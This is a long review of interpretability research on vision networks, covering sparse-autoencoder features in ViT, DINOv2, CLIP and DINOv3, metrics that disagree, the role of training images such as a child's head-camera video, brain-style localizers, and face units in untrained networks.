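Naming neurons one at a time, as Dorszewski and colleagues did, finds at most one concept per neuron. A ViT-B describes each patch with a list of 768 numbers, and photographs show far more than 768 kinds of thing. If a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, the concepts have to share them, and a count of nameable neurons misses some. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that many neurons are polysemantic, and that neurons are only one of many possible sets of axes for reading a layer. The rotation test showed that single units in AlexNet did line up with concepts. There is less reason to expect this of the lists that a transformer passes between layers, because no step in the network applies a nonlinear function to their entries one at a time.

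### Three concepts in two numbers

Suppose a network describes each patch with only two numbers, and adds a fixed direction for each thing it recognises: (0.6, 0.8) for wheels, (0.8, −0.6) for heads and (−1, 0) for windows. A wheel of strength 5 gives (3, 4), a head of strength 5 gives (4, −3) and a window of strength 2 gives (−2, 0). The first number is high for both heads and wheels, the second only for wheels, and neither for windows. Dissection would find one wheel detector, one mixed unit and no window detector, although the network represents all three.

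A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the three directions. It is a small second network whose input is the first network's activations, and it has no connection to masked autoencoders beyond the name. The common TopK version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is a patch's list of numbers and b is a learned offset. W_enc turns the list into one activation for each entry of a dictionary, which is usually many times longer than the list itself. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one entry, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². An older version replaces TopK with ReLU, which sets only negative activations to zero, and adds a penalty λ Σ zᵢ to keep most entries inactive. Each dictionary entry is a feature.

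In the example, suppose the encoder's weights are the three directions themselves, with b = 0 and k = 1. For the wheel patch (3, 4), the activations are 5 for wheels, 0 for heads and −3 for windows. TopK keeps the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. The method also recovers the head and the window. But a patch that contains both the wheel and the window has the list (1, 4), and its activations are 3.8, −1.6 and −1. TopK keeps only the wheel's 3.8, so the window is lost and the rebuilt list is wrong. Concepts can share the same numbers only if few of them occur at once. With 768 numbers, thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less.

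The sparse autoencoder's training loss contains no human concepts. A feature is any direction that helps reconstruct the transformer's activations from a few active entries, so someone still has to check whether it corresponds to an object part such as a wheel.

### Describing 6,600 features by hand

The widest survey of such features is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, first posted in September 2025. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to train TopK autoencoders, layer by layer, on the patch activations of a label-trained ViT-B, CLIP and DINOv2. They kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

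They then compared features with raw neurons in a blind test. For each layer, they drew 640 features and neurons at random and rated each as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not (0), based on the pictures and patches that activated it most. To check whether the researchers' expectations had affected the ratings, sixteen students with no background in this kind of research did the same task. Both groups rated features well above neurons in every layer. Features in the early and late layers were easier to interpret than those in the middle, where some responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points.

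The neurons in this comparison appear to be entries of the 768-dimensional vectors, which Ghiasi and colleagues also found hard to interpret. Raters might have seen a smaller gap in interpretability if the features had been compared with the inner neurons of each layer.

The researchers described 200 features per layer in all three networks, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories. In the label-trained network, colours and lines dominated the early layers and objects the late ones. Many early features depend on the patch grid. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lies within a single patch. The second layer has curve detectors much like those Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. A few layers after the first, a feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

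The appendix has the same breakdown for DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers describe both as similar to the label-trained network, so the progression from colours to objects doesn't seem to depend on labels. This agrees with the neuron names from CLIP-Dissect. But the breakdown gives shares of a sample of 200 features, so it can't show whether one network's dictionary has more object features than another's. The "object" category also includes sky, ground, dogs and dogs' noses, so it doesn't separate whole objects from parts.

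To test whether the networks use these features, the researchers looked for small sets that account for a network's answer. They scored each set by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score for the correct category, G is the full network, C keeps only the chosen features, and ∅ keeps none. If the full network scores 10, the empty one 2 and the chosen set 8, faithfulness is 75%. The table gives averages over sets of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

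| Network | Randomly chosen features | Most influential features | Most influential neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 30.2% | 94.1% | 61.4% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 85.1% | 42.8% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 82.3% | 32.4% |

A few features explain much more of the answer than a few neurons do in all three networks, and the difference is larger in the two trained without category labels. Counting neurons may therefore underrate label-free networks more than it underrates classifiers.

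In some of the sets, features for parts feed into features for objects. In the label-trained network, a late feature for freight cars draws on features for wheels, containers and graffiti in the layer before it. Graffiti is common on freight cars but isn't part of one. The researchers switched off one misleading feature of this kind in each of seven categories. The network then got better at telling real examples from pictures that showed only the misleading clue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing, while its ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%.

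### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2's ViT-B, which represents each image patch as a list of 768 numbers. Reconstructions that use at most eight entries per patch still explain more than 88% of the variance in these lists. Most entries are spread over many of the 768 numbers rather than matching a single one. This is more direct evidence that counting neurons would miss most of what the network represents.

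They then measured which entries matter for three tasks. Each task uses a linear layer on top of DINOv2, so an entry's importance for an output is its average activation multiplied by how much one unit of its direction adds to that output.

Naming the object in an image used the widest range of entries. Many of these were what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in the image except on the object. Outlining objects relied on entries for boundaries, and estimating depth relied on three families of visual cues. Some entries were active only on the registers and reflected properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

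An "Elsewhere" entry carries information about an object, but no Broden annotation could match it. Dissection would label it a background detector or leave it unnamed. DINOv2's dictionary is therefore not mainly a list of object and part detectors, even though the network recognises objects very well.

### Features that match groups of categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether DINOv2's features follow the way people group things. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree, with "corgi" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". For each feature, the team listed the ImageNet categories that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. The score, ontological coverage, is

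coverage = (categories that activate the feature) / (all ImageNet categories in that group)

If a group for whales contains only the killer whale and the grey whale, a feature that responds to exactly these two has a coverage of 1. If the feature also responds to sports cars, the smallest group that includes all three contains hundreds of categories, so coverage falls to almost zero.

Olson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the class token in each of the 40 layers of the largest DINOv2 network:

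| What they scored | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

Training the dictionary matters, since random vectors almost never match a group. Two details weaken the result. The 479 may include detectors for single categories, because a feature that responds to only one category automatically has a coverage of 1. The comparison with original units is also uneven, because an SAE feature is exactly zero for most pictures, while an original unit has some value for every picture. The result for units therefore depends on what counts as a response.

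The strongest evidence comes from layer 36, where 90 features responded to several categories and had a coverage of exactly 1. Some responded to sharks and rays, others to whales, woodwind instruments or warships. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so it had no labels that grouped oboes with flutes. These features are still rare, at about one in a thousand across all layers, and most features in the plotted layers respond either to one category or to many dissimilar ones.

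The dictionary also keeps the information needed to recognise categories. A linear classifier reached 83.8% on ImageNet with DINOv2's SAE features and 83.2% with its original activations. But on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, accuracy was 75.2% with the original activations and 66.3% with the SAE features, so a dictionary built from photographs loses some of what the network represents about other kinds of picture.

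### Recovering scene objects and fish parts from DINOv3

Pixel-by-pixel annotations allow a test closer to network dissection. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on DINOv3's patch vectors for ImageNet photographs. For each class annotated in ADE20K, they then found the entry whose activation best predicted which patches belonged to that class.

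The table gives average precision, which is 1 if an entry ranks every patch of its class above all other patches. A class counts as found if its best entry scores at least 0.3. For comparison, the team used k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and SemiNMF, an older way of splitting activations into parts. The "nested" autoencoder trains dictionaries of several sizes, each inside the next, which encourages some entries to stay general.

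| Network and method | Mean average precision | Classes found |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| DINOv3, PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| DINOv3, SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| DINOv3, standard SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| DINOv3, nested TopK SAE | 0.389 | 57.6% |
| Perception Encoder, nested TopK SAE | 0.110 | 9.2% |

More than half of the scene classes thus have a reasonably good detector among the features of a network trained without labels. The number found depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, since changing the type more than doubled it while DINOv3 stayed the same.

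Perception Encoder learned to match images with captions, so the last row suggests that captions don't help a network form separable features for objects in a scene. But the two networks differ in many other ways, including DINOv3's special training to keep its patch features clean. Perception Encoder's developers also report that its best features come before its last layer, so the result may depend on which layer is used. Beattie and colleagues didn't test a network trained with category labels.

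They repeated the search on fish, training the dictionary on 56,300 photographs without part labels and testing it on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. By the same standard, it recovered seven of the ten parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin, with a mean average precision of 0.543. Parts that covered more patches were easier to find, so a dictionary may miss a part because the part is small or rare.

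Another test used butterflies of the genus *Heliconius*, in which two species can look almost identical. The team ranked features by

selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures of each species, and U/(n₁n₂) is the chance that a random picture of one activates the feature more than a random picture of the other. If that chance is 0.9, selectivity is 0.8. For each of three pairs of lookalikes, a butterfly expert examined the five top features and recognised between 60% and 100% of them as traits that biologists use to tell the pair apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. The species labels served only to rank the features, though the expert was a member of the team and knew which traits to look for. Broden contains no concept for the shape of a hindwing ray, so dissection could never have named these features.

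### CLIP, DINOv2 and a shared dictionary

DINOv2 and CLIP differ in which abstract concepts they represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Samuel Stevens and colleagues (2025) found CLIP features that each respond to pictures associated with one country, such as a feature that responds to both Brazil's flag and its landmarks. They found no counterpart in DINOv2. Flags and landmarks don't look alike, but their captions mention the same country, which plausibly explains why CLIP groups them. Ghiasi and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP's neurons. Failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weaker evidence than finding one, since a different dictionary for the same network might contain it.

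In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on DINOv2, the caption-trained SigLIP and a label-trained ViT together to find what the networks have in common. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same dictionary entries. At each training step, one network's activations for a picture determine which entries are active, and the decoders must rebuild all three networks' activations from those entries. An entry for dog ears therefore helps most if all three networks represent dog ears in some form.

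The shared entries range from colours and textures to parts and objects. Many are parts or objects that people can recognise, which is more informative than finding shared entries at all, because the method rewards sharing. The result agrees with the *Rosetta Neurons* study but doesn't require each concept to have its own neuron.

None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder on a masked autoencoder (MAE), the label-free network with the weakest evidence of object features. Sparse autoencoders look for linear directions, as linear classifiers do, so they might recover few object features from MAE. Training one on MAE would show whether such features form in any label-free network or mainly in those trained to match crops of the same picture.

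### Tests against human annotations

Most of the evidence above depends on people looking at a feature's top pictures or on finding the best match among thousands of dictionary entries. Both methods can make a dictionary look better than it is. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a match comes from chance, using bird photographs with detailed annotations, such as "striped belly", and COCO photographs with object labels.

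They compared the pictures that activate a feature with those that have the annotation. Suppose a feature is active in 100 pictures, 60 of which show a striped belly, and 120 pictures in the whole set show one. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall 0.5, so its F₁ score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is about 0.55. They subtracted the score that the same search achieves with an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, even when its weights are random. This also affects Beattie and colleagues' search, since their dictionary had 16,384 entries and PCA at most 1,024. But k-means also had 16,384 and did worst, so dictionary size can't explain the whole gap.

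Trained dictionaries matched annotations clearly better than untrained ones. But in the main tests, which used CLIP, they did much worse than linear classifiers trained on the same activations, one for each annotation, so single features recover only part of what the network represents. Groups of up to three features matched annotations better than single features. One reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. For "striped belly", one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies.

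A feature can match a concept in photographs because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one thing at a time, for example a plain breast to a spotted one on the same bird. The features for "spotted" should then switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score was close to zero with untrained dictionaries. With trained ones it was positive, but it often fell as dictionaries grew, even while matches with annotations kept improving. Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries and recommend moderate sizes. DINOv2's dictionary of 32,000 entries comes from a larger set of patches, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger dictionary is a better inventory of concepts.

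Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined a related failure called feature absorption, in which a feature for tennis, for example, may not activate when a more specific feature for tennis rackets is active. They found that absorption systematically damages hierarchies of visual features. A general dog feature could likewise fail to respond to beagles and terriers, and would then appear to be a worse dog detector than the network's information allows.

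### Scores that disagree

Without annotations, researchers score interpretability automatically, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT. For their explanation score, one model captions the regions of a picture, and a language model infers from the captions what activates a feature. The language model then predicts the feature's activations on other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

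They also computed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. These are averages over three image collections, and higher is better for both:

| Type of autoencoder | Explanation score, DINOv2 | Explanation score, labels | Monosemanticity, DINOv2 | Monosemanticity, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.090 |
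| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

DINOv2 has the higher explanation score in eight of the nine combinations of autoencoder and image collection, while the label-trained network has the higher monosemanticity score in all nine. There is better evidence that the explanation score measures interpretability. In a survey with 16 people and two features, it correlated at 0.62 with scores based on people's predictions, although this estimate rests on 14 images and is very uncertain. In Klotz and colleagues' checks, the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones or from random activations.

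Even the explanation score is weak evidence that label-free training gives clearer features. Changing the autoencoder raises DINOv2's average score from 0.10 to 0.39, a larger difference than any between the two networks. The language model may also miss features for whole objects, because the captions describe only the textures, shapes and colours in each region.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

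Because sparse autoencoders start from random weights, two trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) found this in language models, where only about 30% of the features in one large dictionary reappeared when they retrained it from a different random start. Fel and colleagues consider this instability a persistent problem for vision models too, so they required every feature in their DINOv2 dictionary to be a mixture of activations from real images. This makes the features more reproducible, but they may still differ from the concepts people use.

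If dictionaries vary between runs, the number of features found depends on both the network and the autoencoder. Another run would presumably find a somewhat different set of features that match category groups, even if the number stayed close to 479. If a feature seems to be missing, such as one for Brazil in DINOv2, it takes several runs to conclude that the network lacks it. Shared dictionaries and repeated runs help because a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an accident of one run.

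Fel and colleagues also question whether a concept is a single direction. In DINOv2, the dictionary's entries are less evenly spread than the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts, and the patches of one picture form smooth, connected clouds. They propose that a patch's activation vector is a sum of several blends, each between a few typical examples. A patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. This is compatible with how attention works, since each attention head averages values from several patches and the network adds up the results. If their hypothesis is right, an animal's head would be a region of the space of activations rather than one direction, and a sparse autoencoder might need many entries to cover it.

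## What the images contribute: a child's video, uncurated photographs and no training

The unlabelled network in *UniMoCo*, the first DINO transformers and MAE all learned from ImageNet without its labels, but people had chosen the photographs by category. ImageNet's builders took category names from WordNet, searched the web for pictures under each name and paid people to confirm that the pictures matched. A network that never receives the label "beagle" still trains on about 1,300 photographs chosen because they show a beagle.

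The layout of the pictures matters too. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object near the middle of the frame. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) calls this an object-centric bias.

DINOv2's web images also reflect human choices, because a program picked them for their resemblance to pictures in curated collections, including ImageNet. When Oquab and colleagues trained a network on the same number of images drawn at random from the same source, it did worse on most of their tests. Those tests measure how useful the features are for tasks such as classification, so they don't show whether random web images produce fewer detectors.

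### Training on whole scenes

Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar outputs for two crops of one photograph. In an ImageNet photograph, both crops usually show parts of the same object. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a couch and the other a dining table, so training pushes the network to represent couches and tables alike. Purushwalkam and Gupta asked why networks trained this way still recognise objects well, and suspected that the layout of ImageNet photographs was the reason.

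To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with MoCo v2 on each of three collections of about 118,000 images. The first was a random tenth of ImageNet. The second was COCO, whose photographs mostly show scenes with several objects. The third consisted of single objects cut out of COCO's photographs. They then trained linear classifiers on each network's output to recognise the objects in PASCAL VOC, once in whole photographs and once in pictures cropped to a single object, and scored them by mean average precision.

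| Training images | Whole photographs | Single objects | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5% |
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6% |
| Single objects cut from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2% |

The network trained on scenes did best on whole photographs and worst on single objects. In a whole photograph, a classifier can rely on the surrounding objects, for example by guessing that there is a couch because there is a television. Without those surroundings, it has to recognise the couch itself.

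Purushwalkam and Gupta tested both COCO networks on whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair, but not both, because the scene-trained network might have done badly on single objects only because it had never trained on tight crops. The network trained on single objects still scored higher, 74.9 to 73.6.

These gaps are only one to three points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The amount of data had a far larger effect. MoCo v2 trained on all of ImageNet scored 90.0 on single objects, compared with 90.1 for a network trained with the labels. The third collection also involved human input, since COCO's annotators had marked where each object was.

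### Units that respond to every example of a category

Purushwalkam and Gupta also made a measurement that gives more information about single units than accuracy does. For each category, they set every unit's threshold so that the unit fires on as many test pictures as the category contains, then computed the share of the category's own pictures on which it fires. If there are 1,200 pictures, 100 in each of 12 categories, each unit fires on 100 pictures. A unit that fires on 62 of the 100 car pictures scores 62% for cars, while a unit with no preference would fire on about eight of them. The final score averages the best ten units for each category.

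The first column of scores below comes from photographs of different objects in the same category, taken from the same angle. The second comes from videos in which something hides varying amounts of an object.

| Method | Training images | Different examples | Partly hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| MoCo v2 | ImageNet | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| PIRL | ImageNet | 53.0% | 84.5% |
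| MoCo v2 | A tenth of ImageNet | 46.2% | 84.0% |
| MoCo v2 | Video frames | 43.8% | 81.7% |
| MoCo v2 with tracked regions | Video frames | 48.8% | 83.3% |

The label-free networks trained on ImageNet score higher than the labelled one on partly hidden objects, presumably because cropping constantly hides parts of objects during training. PIRL, which crops more aggressively than MoCo, scores highest. On different examples of a category, training with labels instead of MoCo v2 adds less than four points, while training on ten times as many photographs adds sixteen.

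The test ignores where in the picture a unit responds, so a unit that responds to the sky around airplanes could score high without being an object detector by the standards of network dissection. Purushwalkam and Gupta also don't report a score for a network with random weights, which would show how much of the 44% to 66% comes from picking the ten best units.

The last row of the table gives results for an alternative to cropping. A program proposed regions of a video frame that might contain an object and followed each one to a later frame by matching its features. Training then treated the two views as copies of the same thing. On different examples, the resulting network did slightly better than one trained on the same number of ImageNet photographs. On single objects from PASCAL VOC, it scored 75.9, against 70.9 for ordinary MoCo v2 trained on the same videos. Tracks drawn by people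 gave nearly the same result, so the method didn't need them. But the videos came from TrackingNet, a collection made for following objects, so people had again picked footage with an object to follow.

### Two years of a child's view

Video from a head-mounted camera is closer to what a person sees than images collected with search terms. Developmental psychologists assembled SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of such video from three children known as S, A and Y. The children wore the camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

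Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on each child's video. They cut the video into 288-second segments and trained the network to predict which segment a frame came from, a task they called temporal classification. Child S's 221 hours of video give about 2,760 segments. Within a segment, the edges and colours change with every turn of the head, while the room, the people and the toys mostly stay the same, so the network can predict the segment best from the things that change slowly.

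The team used labels only for testing. Annotators had noted what the child was looking at in about a quarter of S's videos, and the team turned these notes into 58,000 labelled frames in 26 classes. A linear classifier on the frozen network recognised the classes much better than one on an untrained network or on a hand-designed summary of edge directions, and sometimes better than one on a network trained with ImageNet. The networks trained on A's and Y's video also did well on S's frames, so the result doesn't depend on memorising S's home.

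MoCo v2 did worse than temporal classification on the same video. Orhan and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning suits such video poorly because frames far apart in time can still be very similar. The method would then push apart its representations of similar frames, such as two pictures of the same kitchen.

They also measured how selective single units are for one class, with the index

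CSI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is a unit's average response to its favourite class and μ₂ its average response to the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on car seats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to car seats scores 1.

Most units had low scores, so information about classes was spread over many units. Scores were higher in the layers near the output, as they are in networks trained with labels. A few units were highly selective, and the team shows one each for car seats, computers and floors. They give no scores for the ImageNet network, so it is unclear whether training with labels would have produced more such units.

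The index averages over the whole picture, so it can't show where in the picture the unit responds. In one child's life, car seats appear almost only inside the family car, and the unit may respond to the car's interior instead. The team found a hint of this for cats when they combined the maps of all 1,280 units in the last layer, weighted by their importance for the class "cat". The highlighted area usually covered the cat and some of its surroundings.

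Two of the same researchers, Orhan and Lake (2023), later found the same tendency with a different method. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, they trained networks on the SAYCam video with DINO and similar label-free methods. Given some labelled pixels to learn from, the networks' features located objects much better than random features did. But they were less centred on objects and more sensitive to backgrounds and surface detail, as Purushwalkam and Gupta's account would predict for images that don't put one object in the middle.

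Children do some of this centring themselves by looking at things. *SAYCam* records where the head points but not where the eyes look. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* tested what eye movements add by training networks on views that follow toddlers' real eye movements. With both label-free methods tested, these networks recognised objects better than networks trained with random eye movements or none.

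### Units for things the parents never named

One network trained on child S's video, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), also learned from speech. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published it in 2024. Like CLIP, it learned to match pictures with words, using 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues searched CVCL for units that respond to things the parents had not mentioned.

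They named CVCL's units with CLIP-Dissect, using 30,427 words. The test pictures included everyday objects on white backgrounds, in 200 classes. A class counted as covered if its name was the best match for some unit. They describe CVCL as covering just under half of the classes, and they list 80. Of these, 31 had names in the transcribed speech and 49 did not, including "rug", "stapler" and "binoculars".

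A copy of the network with random weights covered about 28% of the classes (56). Because CLIP-Dissect names every unit, a network with thousands of units gets many object names by accident. The number of names is therefore weak evidence on its own, so Ke and colleagues also tested whether the units could pick out their classes. For each covered class, they took the best-matching unit and showed the network four pictures, one of them from the class. The picture that activated the unit most counted as the answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

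| Network | Learned from | Classes named in the speech | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | The child's video, then speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| DINO | The child's video | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | Web images with captions | 91.6% | 88.7% |

CVCL's units did about as well on things the parents hadn't named as on things they had named. They also did far better than CVCL's own method of comparing each picture with the word, which was right only 36.2% of the time.

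*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) reports that CVCL's image network first learned from the child's video alone. The team then froze it, and the speech changed only one added linear layer that connects the pictures with the words. So the convolutional units can't have learned "chair" or "rug" from the parents' speech. Ke and colleagues take the near-equal scores of CVCL and DINO as a sign that different label-free methods reach similar results on the same data. But speech never reached the convolutional layers of either network, so the two may be almost identical. The comparison does support a stronger claim than the one they set out to test, that these units formed from images without words.

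It is less certain how good the units are. The white-background pictures were also used to name the units, so a unit chosen partly for its response to pictures of rugs, for example, was then tested on rugs from the same collection. The test also left out classes without a matching unit. Whether an object counts as named in the speech depends partly on spelling. "Ceilingfan" and "toyhorse" count as absent because the collection writes each as one word, although "fan" is on the list of words the parents used.

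Ke and colleagues also ran network dissection with Broden's concepts. In the early layers, CVCL and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet both had mainly units for simple features such as colours, in similar numbers. In the deeper layers, CVCL matched fewer different concepts, and the shortfall was largest for objects and scenes. They attribute this to the limited range of things one child sees, which is plausible because many of the things in Broden aren't in S's house. But the ImageNet network was trained with labels as well as more varied pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the labels.

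### Faces, bodies and places

Brain researchers find detectors with a functional localizer. They show a person pictures from several categories, such as faces, bodies, places and words, and mark the parts of the brain that respond reliably more to one category than to the others. The same test works on the units of a network.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words in networks trained on natural images with contrastive methods. The training used no labels for these categories. Switching off a group of these units harmed the recognition of some things more than others, and the pattern of damage depended on the group. Bau and colleagues had found similar specialisation in a scene classifier trained with labels. Training without labels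 can therefore also produce units that a network depends on to recognise particular kinds of thing.

Prince and colleagues also used the units to predict the responses of the matching regions in people's brains. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units' activations,

ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0 and most wᵢ = 0

The ban on negative weights matters because an ordinary weighted sum can produce a face response from units that don't prefer faces. Suppose one unit responds equally to faces and dogs and another responds only to dogs. Subtracting the second from the first gives a response only to faces. Without negative weights, this subtraction isn't possible, so the units have to resemble the brain region to begin with. Under this restriction, the selective units predicted responses in all the corresponding face, body, scene and word regions.

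In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) used a localizer to find face and scene units in networks trained without labels. They then tested whether these units shared the finer preferences of the brain's face and place areas, such as those for curved shapes, living things, large objects and the layout of a space. The units shared most of these preferences.

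*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* reports that contrastive networks trained without labels capture the structure of brain responses about as well as networks trained on categories. Newer label-free networks that recognised categories better did not match brain responses any more closely.

A localizer is also more lenient than network dissection. A unit passes if it responds twice as strongly to faces as to bodies, scenes and words, even if it responds as strongly to clocks as to faces, since the localizer may not include clocks. Calling such units face-selective is safer than calling them face detectors.

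### Starting from random weights

An untrained network shows how much of this structure comes from the network's design and the method of counting detectors. Chance alone can't produce detectors in network dissection. If a unit highlights 0.5% of all pixels at random and a concept covers a share p of them, the expected overlap is 0.005p and the union is 0.005 + p − 0.005p. The IoU, which is the overlap divided by the union, therefore never exceeds 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff. But random filters respond to brightness and contrast, so a few might still match a colour or a texture.

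Zhou and colleagues dissected an AlexNet with random weights but report its result only in charts. Their study of an AlexNet training on Places205 is a usable substitute. Object and part detectors began to appear in that network only after about 10,000 steps, so it had few or none at the start.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They gave AlexNets with random weights grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of other object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other objects (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, the last convolutional layer had an average of 250 such units, and the first layer had almost none.

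If no unit had any preference, about 43 of the layer's 43,264 units would cross that threshold by chance, and only half of those would favour faces. Chance therefore does not explain the 250. But a random filter always responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, and any regular difference between the face pictures and the rest can make a unit pass, so the test does not show which difference these units respond to.

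Baek and colleagues tested two low-level explanations for the units' responses to faces. To check whether the units responded to local features such as an eye, they cut faces into patches and rearranged them. To check whether the units responded to the texture of skin and hair, they used pictures that keep a face's texture statistics but lose its arrangement. The units responded no more to either kind of picture than to other objects, but they did respond to new faces from four other sets, including computer-generated ones. The number of face-selective units hardly changed when the team made the random weights much smaller or twice as large.

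These controls rule out local detail and texture as explanations, but not a coarse pattern of light and dark, such as a bright oval with two dark spots in its upper half, because scrambling destroys that too. Patterns built from the units' responses to random light and dark blobs looked like crude faces. A second method produced more detailed patterns, but it used an image generator trained on ImageNet, which may have added the detail. Similar units turned up for the other kinds of object, with preferred patterns that looked like flowers, for example, so the result isn't specific to faces.

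Baek and colleagues count each position on a channel's map as a separate unit, so the layer has 43,264 units rather than 256. They do this because positions on the same map prefer different things, even though they share a filter. A face-selective position can sit next to one that ignores faces. This is the clearest sign that the untrained network lacks detectors that respond to an object anywhere in the image. Its units respond to a face only when it falls in the right place, while a trained lamp detector highlights the lamp wherever it is in the room, which lets dissection match its map with the lamp's outline.

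Features from untrained networks probably don't work well for a turned head either. *Challenging the Classical View* took features from an untrained network, trained a classifier on faces photographed from two angles, and tested it on a third angle. The classifier named the expression correctly about 16% of the time in every layer tested, close to chance, and the person 6% to 14% of the time. The network's later layers were generally no better than its first.

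Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections could give a young brain a rough preference that experience then refines. They cite a study in which monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face areas. Le and colleagues' search for a face neuron allows a similar comparison in a network. Training on video frames without detected faces raised the best neuron's accuracy by 5.5 points over random weights, and leaving the faces in added another 9.2 points.
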